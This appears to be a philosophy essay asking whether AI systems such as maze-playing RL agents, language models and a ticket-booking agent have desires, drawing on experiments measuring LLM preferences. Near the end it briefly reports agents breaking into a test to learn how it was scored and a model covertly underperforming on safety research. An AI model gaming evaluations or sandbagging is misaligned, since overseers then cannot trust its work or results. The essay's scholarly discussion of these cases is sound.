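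The *value estimate* is the player's own prediction of how much reward will follow from a position, usually with later rewards counting for less. If each further step multiplies the reward by 0.9, then a position one step from the coin is worth 1, a position two steps away is worth 0.9, and a position three steps away is worth 0.81. Nobody tells the player these figures. It learns them by comparing one estimate with the next. When it moves from position *s* to position *s′* and the reward is *r*, a standard method changes its estimate *V*(*s*) by

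α[*r* + 0.9*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)],

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose α is 0.1, and the player moves, without reward, from a position it rates at 0.5 to one it rates at 0.8. The bracket comes to 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so its estimate for the first position rises to 0.522. (Some programs have no value estimate, and training simply strengthens the moves that came before high rewards.)

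The *goal pursued* is what the player's moves tend to bring about across many situations. To find out what it is, the developers could put the coin in the bottom left corner. If the player still heads for the top right corner, it was pursuing that corner, even though every reward it earned was for the coin.

The value estimate resembles a desire, because the player chooses the moves that lead to highly rated positions. It also behaves like a belief, because it is a prediction that can be mistaken and that training corrects to fit the rewards. Some philosophers think that a single state, which they call a "besire", can have both directions of fit, and a value estimate might be an example.

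### Desires as dispositions to act

On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an account that defines desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, not by any feeling. The simplest version says that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. This wrongly counts tics as desires, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Michael Smith's version therefore adds belief, so that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defines desire and belief together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief,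 along with one's others, were true.

To want something, a machine would therefore need several ways of reaching an outcome and information that it uses to choose among them. A maze player that makes the same turns in every maze has something closer to a fixed habit than a desire. On Stalnaker's definition, a player that gets to the corner from any starting point and around any wall plausibly wants to get there.

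Even a disposition to do what one believes will bring about an outcome may not amount to wanting it. Dennis Stampe imagined a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and whose belief makes her serve that way. She has such a disposition, but she doesn't want to double fault. Similarly, a language model told not to mention elephants might mention them because the word was in its instructions. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid such cases by saying that a desire must have the *function* of producing action, which the tennis player's belief about her serve does not have.

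The common claim that a language model only wants to predict the next word is better understood as a description of its training than of a desire. The first stage of training certainly selects for accurate prediction, but an employer who hires the fastest typists doesn't thereby hire people who want to type fast. Smith's theory suggests a test. A system that wanted its predictions to come true would do whatever it believed would make them come true. When a model generates text, it supplies the next word itself, so it could write text that is very easy to predict, such as one word over and over. The first stage of training could not have encouraged this strategy, because the next word always came from a finished document that the model's output could not change. Models at this stage do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, but this looks more like the stutter than a plan to make prediction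 easier.

It isn't clear that a model at this stage wants anything else, either. It continues whatever document it is given, so any wants that show up in the text last no longer than the document. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

Training as an assistant changes this. In very different conversations, an assistant tends to answer the question, ask for information it lacks, and try again when its first attempt fails. On Smith's theory, this is at least a candidate for a desire to help. And since assistant training usually includes reinforcement learning, "it was only trained to predict the next word" is not even an accurate history of an assistant. (How steady an assistant's preferences are is something that experimenters can measure.)

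### Desires as what drives learning

Schroeder argues that action and pleasure are only the usual effects of desire. On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In people, the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system does this. It follows that a creature unable to move or feel could want sunny days if it represented them and learned from them in the right way. Many philosophers find this outlandish, but defenders can answer that desire is a natural kind, and natural kinds may turn out to lack the features people most readily associate with them.

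The theory seems to fit reinforcement learning, though it is hard to say which system has the desire. In the maze game, the training software checks whether the player has reached the coin and issues the reward. If this software is part of the system, the system represents reaching the coin and learns from it, so it wants the coin even while the player is walking to an empty corner. If the software is not part of the system, it merely adjusts the player from outside. The question doesn't come up for a rat, because its reward system is in its brain.

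Desires would also stop when learning stops. On a strict reading, the maze player stopped wanting anything when its training ended, although it still plays exactly as it did before. Likewise, rewards shaped the Lyon agent during training, but it receives none while buying the ticket. It does adjust to what it reads during a run, and one could call this learning, but it is not obviously *reward-based* learning.

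This makes the theory a poor guide to whether the purchase was an action. For Davidson, a pro-attitude has to cause the action, but two systems with the same weights and the same input would buy the same ticket even if only one of them was still in training.

### Seeing something as good

Socrates may have held that to want something is just to think it good. David Lewis argued that this view conflicts with decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, because a rational person revises beliefs and desires by different rules. He showed that equating the strength of a desire with the degree of a belief about goodness leads to inconsistencies. Some philosophers have tried to restate the view to avoid his proof. Stampe and Graham Oddie instead compare desire to perception. They hold that to want something is for it to *appear* good, much as a stranger may look like Mikhail Gorbachev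 whatever one believes about who he is.

A maze player's value estimate ranks positions much as a thermometer's readings rank rooms by temperature, but the player also uses its ranking to choose moves. If that use is what makes the estimate an appearance of goodness, then the perceptual theory relies on the action-based theory to explain what it takes for a machine to want something.

A language model has the opposite difficulty. It can discuss goodness at length. It can explain why a non-refundable ticket is a bad choice for a traveller whose plans may change, and what a torturer would find good about an afternoon's work. This fluency doesn't show that anything appears good *to it*. But rats seem to want to get away from cats, and they probably don't represent anything as good. If rats can want things without representing them as good, a machine might too.

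### The case for desires in language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems have desires on most of the leading theories. These systems, which they call language agents, include the characters in the simulated town of Smallville. Every observation a character makes goes into a file as an English sentence. A language model scores these memories for importance, picks out those relevant to the situation, draws general conclusions about the character's values and relationships, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. The best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the file of the form "You desire that…".

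On dispositional theories, the character planning the party has a desire because it tends to act in ways that would produce a successful party, given what it has observed. Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism requires beliefs and desires to have contents that can match or fail to match the world, to have causal powers, and to largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in the file meet all three conditions, and that the characters therefore have a language of thought, which is English. On Lewis's functionalism, a desire is whatever state plays the role that common sense gives to desire, and the designers built the file to play that role. T. M. Scanlon ties desire to attention, and the characters consult their goals when deciding whether something new deserves attention.

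One could reply that the sentence in the file, "You desire to hold a party", is not a desire, because it has no effect unless the language model already tends to act on sentences like it. If the model were replaced with one that reviewed the file as a short story, the sentence would still be there, but the system would not plan a party. So the file resembles the shopper's list, and the pro-attitude is whatever makes the system treat the file as a list of things to do.

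This corrects the argument more than it refutes it, since the system as a whole would still have the disposition to bring about a party. But it leaves open what the system wants. If someone deletes the party from the character's description and the character drops the plan at once, perhaps it only ever wanted to live up to its description. Similarly, the Lyon agent may want to get the user to Lyon, or it may want to do whatever the user asks. But both are pro-attitudes, and either, with a suitable belief, would rationalise buying the ticket.

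A second difficulty comes from fiction. A novelist might work out, at every step, what each of her characters would do given their beliefs and desires. The characters would seem to have states that play the right roles, but surely they don't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond with the example of a marionette. However well its movements fit a set of desires, we have to explain each movement by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that a system has desires only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning anyone else's mental states about that behaviour.

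The Lyon agent passes this test, since nobody had any thoughts about its buying the 41-euro ticket. Microsoft fails, because when it sues Google, the lawyer who files the papers has beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this result. But on a strict reading, a dancer who follows a choreographer's every instruction would also fail, even though she may badly want to dance. The test probably needs to allow for agents who adopt other people's plans as their own.

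Counting theories also shows only a limited amount, because many of the theories that support attributing desires to language agents are variations on one idea, that desires are the states that, together with beliefs, explain behaviour. Anyone who rejects that idea will reject all of those theories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge two kinds of theory that may count against language agents having desires. One is psychofunctionalism, which takes the role of desire from the scientific study of human minds and so may exclude anything built very differently. The other ties desire to pleasure.

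### Whether wanting requires consciousness

Galen Strawson suggested that wanting something is primarily a matter of being pleased if it comes about and displeased if it doesn't. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, defends an amended version. He imagines Charlotte, who wants to see an obscure sport again but would lose interest as soon as she was sure that she would or wouldn't see it. She isn't disposed to feel pleased on learning that she will see it, but she enjoys imagining it. So Smithies proposes that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when imagining it, or to feel displeasure when imagining the opposite.

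A machine would then have to imagine and to feel. A maze player that works through possible moves in advance may do something like imagining, but the high number it attaches to an imagined position is not a feeling. Smithies denies that desires are possible for zombies (creatures that behave as people do but have no experiences) or for "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other positive or negative emotion. So on his view, a machine could be conscious and still have no desires.

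Smithies' most forceful argument uses an example from Warren Quinn. A man is in an odd state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies holds that whatever we want for its own sake gives us at least some reason to pursue it, and this man's compulsion gives him no reason to turn on radios. Smithies concludes that the man is motivated to turn them on without wanting to, because he takes no pleasure in the thought of doing so. A sceptic could say that the Lyon agent is in the same position with train tickets.

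The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats with raised dopamine ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when eating it. Rats with depleted dopamine could starve unless someone fed them, yet they still showed the usual signs of pleasure at the taste. Motivation can evidently change without a matching change in pleasure. These findings don't settle which use of the word "desire" is correct. A defender of the action-based theory will say that the first group wanted the food more without liking it more, whereas Smithies says that this extra motivation is not desire.

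Against theories of this kind, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a person could want to do their duty without taking pleasure in it. They add that if aliens arrived, we could plausibly learn what they wanted while still wondering whether they had any experiences. Smithies answers the first point by denying that the dutiful person has a desire, since people sometimes do things only because they believe they should. This answer protects his theory of desire but makes the theory matter much less for action, because it grants that people can act for reasons without desires in his sense. Davidson lists a sense of duty among the pro-attitudes.

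The hedonic theory says that wanting something requires only a disposition to feel. People keep this disposition while they are asleep, so the fact that they still want things then doesn't show that an unconscious machine, which never had it, could want anything. It is also uncertain which machines are unconscious. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious if it is broadcast to many parts of a system, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the shared memory file of a Smallville character may already meet this condition. Even if it does, it would still be an open question whether the character can feel pleasure.

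Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief suggests a compromise. He thinks that believing something means having a cluster of dispositions to behave, think and feel in certain ways, and that a creature with only some of them is a borderline believer. Desires, such as Nora's desire for tea, can be treated the same way. A machine that would go to great lengths for an outcome but could never look forward to it would be a borderline case of wanting, and what it did to bring that outcome about would be a borderline case of action.

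Kenneth Himma has argued that *moral* agency requires consciousness. On his view, as Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise moral requirements, which only a conscious being can do. But this is a condition for deserving blame. As they note, a bear that takes food from campers is an agent, although nobody holds it morally responsible. Himma's condition therefore doesn't rule out an unconscious machine that wants things and acts.

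### Whether wanting requires something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland said in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Noë makes a similar point in *Rage against the machine*. He thinks everything people care about comes from the difficulty and discomfort they constantly meet, and that without such disturbance they would have no goals or tasks. A child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves, and Noë doubts we would recognise a game as human if this could never happen in it. Computers make moves in games that matter to us, but they "don't have concerns of their own."

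Noë also argues that human activity always contains, at least potentially, reflection on itself and resistance to its own rules. Pianists fight with the piano, and speakers quarrel about words as they use them. Siddharth Muthukrishnan, in a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024), reconstructs the argument with the premise that nothing thinks or does anything unless its activity is entangled with reflection in this way. He objects that this would exclude too much of what people do, such as scratching an itch, which people seldom do with any thought about how it should be done. The words "at least potentially" weaken the requirement, but a machine that can criticise its plan and write a better one seems to meet the weaker version, at least outwardly. The point about concern is harder to answer, because a machine could revise a plan without caring how it turns out.

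Formosa and colleagues explain what it would take for things to matter to a system by drawing on enactivism, an approach on which minds arise from a living body's continual interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances, and so keeps itself alive. They count this as basic agency, which they don't think requires consciousness. They argue that current AI systems only optimise objectives that people have set in advance and cannot adapt on their own to new contexts, and that these systems' pursuit of goals is more apparent than real.

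The claim about adaptation is the weakest part of this argument. The Lyon agent searches again when a fare goes up, and a maze player in training changes its behaviour with experience. The fact that someone else set a system's objective bears on whose goal it is, but does not show that there is no goal, since the bacterium did not choose survival either.

The remaining objection is that nothing is at stake for the machine. If the ticket is for the wrong day, the user misses her appointment, but the agent is not harmed. Yet people want many things that won't affect how well their own lives go. A dying man, for example, may want his neighbour to have his garden tools. Enactivists can reply that only a creature that began with needs could have come to want such things. The objection would then be a claim about the history that wanting requires, much like Davidson's claim about thought, and it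 would need its own argument.

It is also unclear what a need is. If it is just a condition that a system must maintain to keep going, then a robot vacuum cleaner meets a need when it returns to its dock with a low battery, and engineers could easily give the Lyon agent a need of this kind too. Few people would think that this made the difference between wanting and not wanting. If a need is something whose absence is *bad for* the system, the vacuum cleaner probably has none, but then we have to know what makes anything bad for a system. On one popular theory of wellbeing, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss at length, things go badly for you when your desires are frustrated. That would make the argument circular, because we would have to know whether the machine has desires to know whether it has needs. If pain is what makes things bad, the argument becomes the one about consciousness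 again.

Critics of machine desire often appeal to both feeling and need, but something can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The bacterium has needs but presumably feels nothing. Formosa and colleagues credit it with a goal, while on the view Smithies defends, it wants nothing.

### What Davidson's pro-attitudes require

The choice of theory makes a large difference to the verdict on each system:

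| What wanting consists in | Maze player | Language model before assistant training | Lyon agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible pursuit of an outcome in light of beliefs | Probably wants the corner | Nothing stable | Probably wants to get the user to Lyon, or to do as she asks |
| Using representations of an outcome to drive reward-based learning | Wants the coin, but only in training and only if the reward software is part of it | Doubtful, since its training used no rewards | At most during training |
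| An outcome's appearing good | Only if a value estimate is an appearance of goodness | Doubtful | Unclear |
| A disposition to feel pleasure in imagining an outcome | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel |
| Concern that grows out of a living thing's needs | No | No | No |

Davidson's notion of a pro-attitude does not commit him to the view that wanting requires pleasure or a connection to staying alive. His pro-attitudes include social conventions and economic prejudices, which people can act on without pleasure and which have little to do with staying alive. He also does not require a belief that the deed is good. In his example, a man can give in to a yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing it would be worth doing.

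The man with the radios is a test case for how little Davidson requires. He is disposed to turn on radios and believes that pressing this button will turn one on, so he seems to have a primary reason. But Davidson also says that a reason shows there was something to be said for the deed from the agent's point of view, and Quinn argues that the man sees nothing to be said for it. Davidson therefore seems to require slightly more than a disposition, though he doesn't say what. In the Lyon case, the agent might at least have seen something in the ticket, since it was the cheapest way to arrive by noon. A sceptic will ask what the agent sees in getting the user there by noon. People also run out of answers to such questions, though they can usually answer more of them first.

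Ludwig reads Davidson as treating desires much as decision theory does. Each desire has a weight, and the weights fix the value *V* of every outcome that an action might have. A rational agent then chooses the action with the highest expected value:

EV(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × *V*(outcome)

Suppose the Lyon agent assigns a weight of 100 to arriving by noon and −1 to each euro spent. It gives the 41-euro train a 95% chance of arriving in time and the 29-euro coach a 2% chance. The train is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 41 = 54, and the coach 0.02 × 100 − 29 = −27. On this reading, a desire affects action only through its weight, and evaluative judgements only express the weights or are inferred from them. The agent need not do the sum, but it has to choose as if the weights were reasonably steady. If it would pay 60 euros for the train on one run and refuse to pay 45 on the next, with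 nothing else changed, it would be hard to say what it wanted.

Robert Myers reads Davidson differently. His example is a chess player who wants to win only to develop her skill, and so has no inclination at all to win by unnerving her opponent. Myers concludes that pro-attitudes depend on a person's beliefs, taken as a whole, about what there is reason to do. Ludwig replies that a stronger preference for developing skill explains the case just as well. If Myers is right, a machine would need views about what is worth doing, and those views would have to shape what it wants. His reading would also bring Davidson much closer to theories on which wanting something is seeing it as good.

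On either reading, Davidson still demands a lot, because he thought that nothing could have just one desire. Ordinary desires compete with other values, change with experience and weaken when they are repeatedly frustrated. The thermostat's supposed desire for a warm room competes with nothing, and the thermostat would send the same signal to a broken boiler for ever. The Lyon agent has to weigh the fare against the deadline, and if the payment failed ten times, it might give up on the train and ask the user whether she could arrive an hour late. If it kept submitting the same payment all night, there would be much less reason to think that it wanted to get her to Lyon.

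## What experiments show about the preferences of language models

The Lyon agent's purchase is a single choice, which too many explanations fit. If the agent wants to get its user to Lyon by noon, it should also choose the train when she words her request differently, or when the booking site lists the coach first. It should do other things that serve the same end, such as warning her about a strike. It should also accept some difficulty, perhaps by restarting a long search after a site crashes. On any theory that ties desire to action, a pro-attitude should produce behavior of these kinds.

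Most experiments on language models measure preferences, and a preference is not quite a pro-attitude. A man who would rather lose a finger than a hand does not want to lose a finger. But he makes that choice because he wants to keep the use of his hand, and someone who saw enough of his choices could infer that.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Suppose an experimenter presents a train, a coach and a plane to a model in pairs, and asks which of the two it would prefer to book. A utility function gives each option a number, with the preferred option in each pair getting the higher one. No utility function can fit preferences that go round in a circle. If the model prefers the train to the coach, the coach to the plane and the plane to the train, the train's number would have to be higher than itself.

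Preferences are intransitive when they form a cycle, as when someone prefers a coach ticket to a plane ticket, a train ticket to a coach ticket, and a plane ticket to a train ticket. That person might pay a little for each swap and end up with the ticket they started with. It would also be hard to say which ticket they wanted, because they would always prefer another. Some cycles occur by chance. A model that chose at random between the options in each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles.

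Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers fit probabilities instead of fixed rankings. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assumed that the utility of an option *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), following a bell curve. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

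where Φ is the standard function that turns a distance along a bell curve into a probability. Suppose that all the variances are 1, and that the model picks the train over the coach 76% of the time and the coach over the plane 64% of the time. Averages of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit these figures, and they predict that it will pick the train over the plane 86% of the time. If it mostly picks the plane instead, no set of averages will fit all three results. Researchers usually fit the averages to some of a model's choices and then check them against choices they held back.

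A good fit shows that the model's choices follow a pattern, but not that the model wants anything. A program that always picked whichever option came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle in its choices. So consistency is necessary for this kind of evidence, but a system can easily be consistent without wanting anything.

### How consistent the choices are

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose which question to answer from each of 900 pairs. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Some models also strongly favoured whichever option was in a certain position, which can itself produce cycles. Without those models, the correlation weakened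 to −0.60. In a similar experiment with office work, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Mazeika and colleagues had found the same trend a year earlier in 23 models, using 500 imagined outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled were cycles. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

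Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from models' activations, and the predictions were more accurate in larger models. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a similar result for choices between tasks. The utilities from three repetitions of that experiment correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. But as with the Othello network, researchers would have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses this information to choose.

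Results are more mixed when the choices involve risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose investment portfolios and concluded that the models' preferences are broadly stable and measurable, though models from different companies chose quite different portfolios. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) found only moderate coherence.

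### Changing the format of the question

In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They took this as evidence that the model had values nobody had meant to give it.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format of the question was responsible, since the model had to favour one country or the other. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 11. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair.

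This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o wants Japanese people to live more than it wants Americans to, but the forced choices could still reflect a preference. An employer might sincerely say that a man and a woman are equally qualified and still hire the man every time. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. The neutral answer could be a denial of that preference, or the forced answer could be an arbitrary way to break a tie. A tendency that only breaks ties is a poor candidate for a pro-attitude, because it doesn't suggest that the model sees anything in one outcome that the other lacks.

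Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. The ratings changed considerably when the researchers asked for reasons first, or told the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

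These findings cast the most doubt on studies that use only one wording. Mazeika and colleagues varied the order of the options and averaged the results, which removes a bias towards "A" or "B" but cannot correct for the lack of a neutral answer, because neither version included one.

### Choices that have consequences

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang and colleagues made models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model might choose whether to convert 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and then have to convert them. In other trials the work was creative, such as writing crossword clues. For the same length of output, models chose the shorter job more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

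In the experiment with pairs of questions, the models tended to avoid any question whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Based on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven, other things being equal. Nearly all the models most preferred a set of questions designed to elicit the kind of writing they produce when they can write anything, which is mostly contemplative essays.

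Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are not a straightforward product of training, since a company selling an assistant has no reason to make it dislike tedious work. A reply in the forum discussion *do llms have desires* suggests another possibility, that a model reporting that it likes a task may be predicting how well it will do. A list of 40 conversions has twice as many chances for error as a list of 20. But a model that chose the shorter list to avoid errors would still have a pro-attitude towards getting things right. So the experiment is better evidence that these models have some pro-attitude than evidence of which one they have.

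It is also unclear how much effort the longer task takes a model. Wang and colleagues measure effort by the amount of text a model produces, which they acknowledge is only a proxy.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, used explicit prices. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let each model explore four virtual rooms containing letters to read and answer. The letters in one room matched the model's stated interests, and those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the interests room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, entering the criticism room earned 20 coins and entering the interests room earned 2. The table gives the average number of letters each model read per session in the interests room, followed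 by the number in the criticism room.

| Model | No coins | Interests cost more | Criticism pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4's choices roughly matched the preferences it had stated, even when acting on them cost ten times as much. Sonnet 4's choices did too until a different room paid more coins, and Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference until it could earn coins. But the price was not high, because the models started with 200 coins, had nothing else to spend them on, and could keep reading in a room after paying once. The models were also not told what the coins were for, so it is hard to say why a model sought them. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 sometimes got stuck in loops, and Opus 4 sometimes acted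 as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a 42-item questionnaire about wellbeing. Irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word, generally altered the scores. So even the models whose stated interests matched their choices did not describe themselves consistently.

### Whether preferences affect other behaviour

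If a system desires something, the desire should show up in more than its choices between descriptions of that thing. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked five leading models to compare 72 entities that people might donate to, two at a time, and separately to rank 36 of them. For every model, the ranking derived from the comparisons correlated with the direct ranking at 0.91 or higher.

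The preferences also predicted the models' advice. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 or higher. The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved entities they liked less. This is good evidence of consistency, but asking which entity a user should donate to is not very different from asking which one the model prefers.

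Slama and colleagues then had the models answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, but one showed the opposite tendency and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

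Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more direct test. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

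The models could have done better work. When the prompt stressed that the competition was important and that the models had to perform well, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the utilities are not desires that motivate the models. But on Davidson's account, a desire leads to action only together with a suitable belief. A model that wanted the people saved but did not believe in the sponsor would have had no reason to try harder. People can also care about an outcome without it affecting how well they work. Most surgeons presumably operate just as carefully on patients they dislike, because they want to do the job well whoever the patient is. Similarly, Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their weaker preferences.

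Another of Zhou and Ackerman's results makes disbelief a less likely explanation. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models that didn't refuse wrote worse entries, which beat those written with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. So what the sponsor would do with the money could affect how well the models wrote. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The models' aversion to harm seems to have affected their work, while their ranking of nationalities did not. If so, the aversion is a much better candidate for a pro-attitude than the ranking is. Alternatively, harmful words in a prompt might make a model write worse even if it has no view of the outcome.

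*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models show in standard economic questionnaires with those that best explain their moves in strategic games against other players. The preferences shown in the questionnaires did not consistently account for the moves.

### Whether models use their full abilities

A system that wants something should use its capabilities to get it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use them towards a given goal. Success alone is a poor measure of this willingness, because a weak but determined system may fail where a capable but indifferent one succeeds.

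Suppose the Lyon agent nearly always picks the cheaper of two fares when that is its only task, but often books the more expensive train when it has to arrange a whole journey. It is then falling short of its own ability. Everitt and colleagues looked for such shortfalls on four tasks and found that most models were not fully goal-directed. They tested models from early 2025 or before, but the effect of encouragement in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that some later models also use less than their full ability by default. However, combining several skills may itself be a skill, so a model that books the wrong train might be losing track of the fares rather than failing to try.

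*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests an agent's basic capabilities and then alters its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks where it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected what it did. Its successes are what one would expect of a system that wants to reach its goal, while the effect of the cues suggests that something other than the goal can control its behaviour.

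### Tool-using agents

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but only suggestive evidence that they have stable dispositions to act. One worry is that a model on its own can only produce text. They reply that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein's first evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split some money, and neither player gets any unless the other (the responder) accepts. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3 offered more as the proposer if it had already played the responder. GPT-4 didn't, but it demanded less as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can adapt their plans to other agents.

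They find coding agents more striking, since these can break a large job into parts, write and test the code, and try something else when a plan fails. But they give three reasons for caution: users set the agents' goals, each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training and instructions may leave an agent with competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

Of these problems, the lack of memory matters least when judging whether a system acts, since the Lyon agent has to keep its goal only until it has bought the ticket. The patchwork is a bigger problem, but it is a matter of degree, and people's motives also conflict. Later agents offer many more chances to see whether one goal persists through a series of obstacles. An agent that tries four different ways to fix the same fault gives better evidence of what it is trying to do than a model that answers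 "A" or "B" four hundred times.

Investigators now explain the conduct of AI agents by their motives. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents during a test and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did weaker work on some safety research and associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts.

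METR's explanation distinguishes between two motives that would lead an agent to look for different things, as a good explanation of a person's conduct would. But METR arrived at it after the agents had acted, and it would be better supported if the proposed motive also predicted what they did next. OpenAI's finding resembles the effect of harmful causes on the quality of models' writing, but in a newer model doing more demanding work. OpenAI did not find exactly what made the work weaker, so the doubts may have accompanied the weaker work without producing it.

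Neither case shows that the motive would appear elsewhere. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So an assistant that is scrupulous about money in conversation may not be when it books trains.

### How much instability is compatible with having desires

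Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. Besides the idea that each conversation involves a separate agent, they suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce the varied behaviour. Almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, so this suggestion would have to predict which rewordings change the answer.

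People's choices are unstable too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose the same programme when told instead that 400 people would die.

The wording changed how these people weighed certainty against risk, but nobody concludes that they had no desires about the disease. Under both descriptions they presumably wanted fewer deaths, and would have chosen a programme certain to save 500 people over one certain to save 200. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that people's stated preferences also often differ from what they do.

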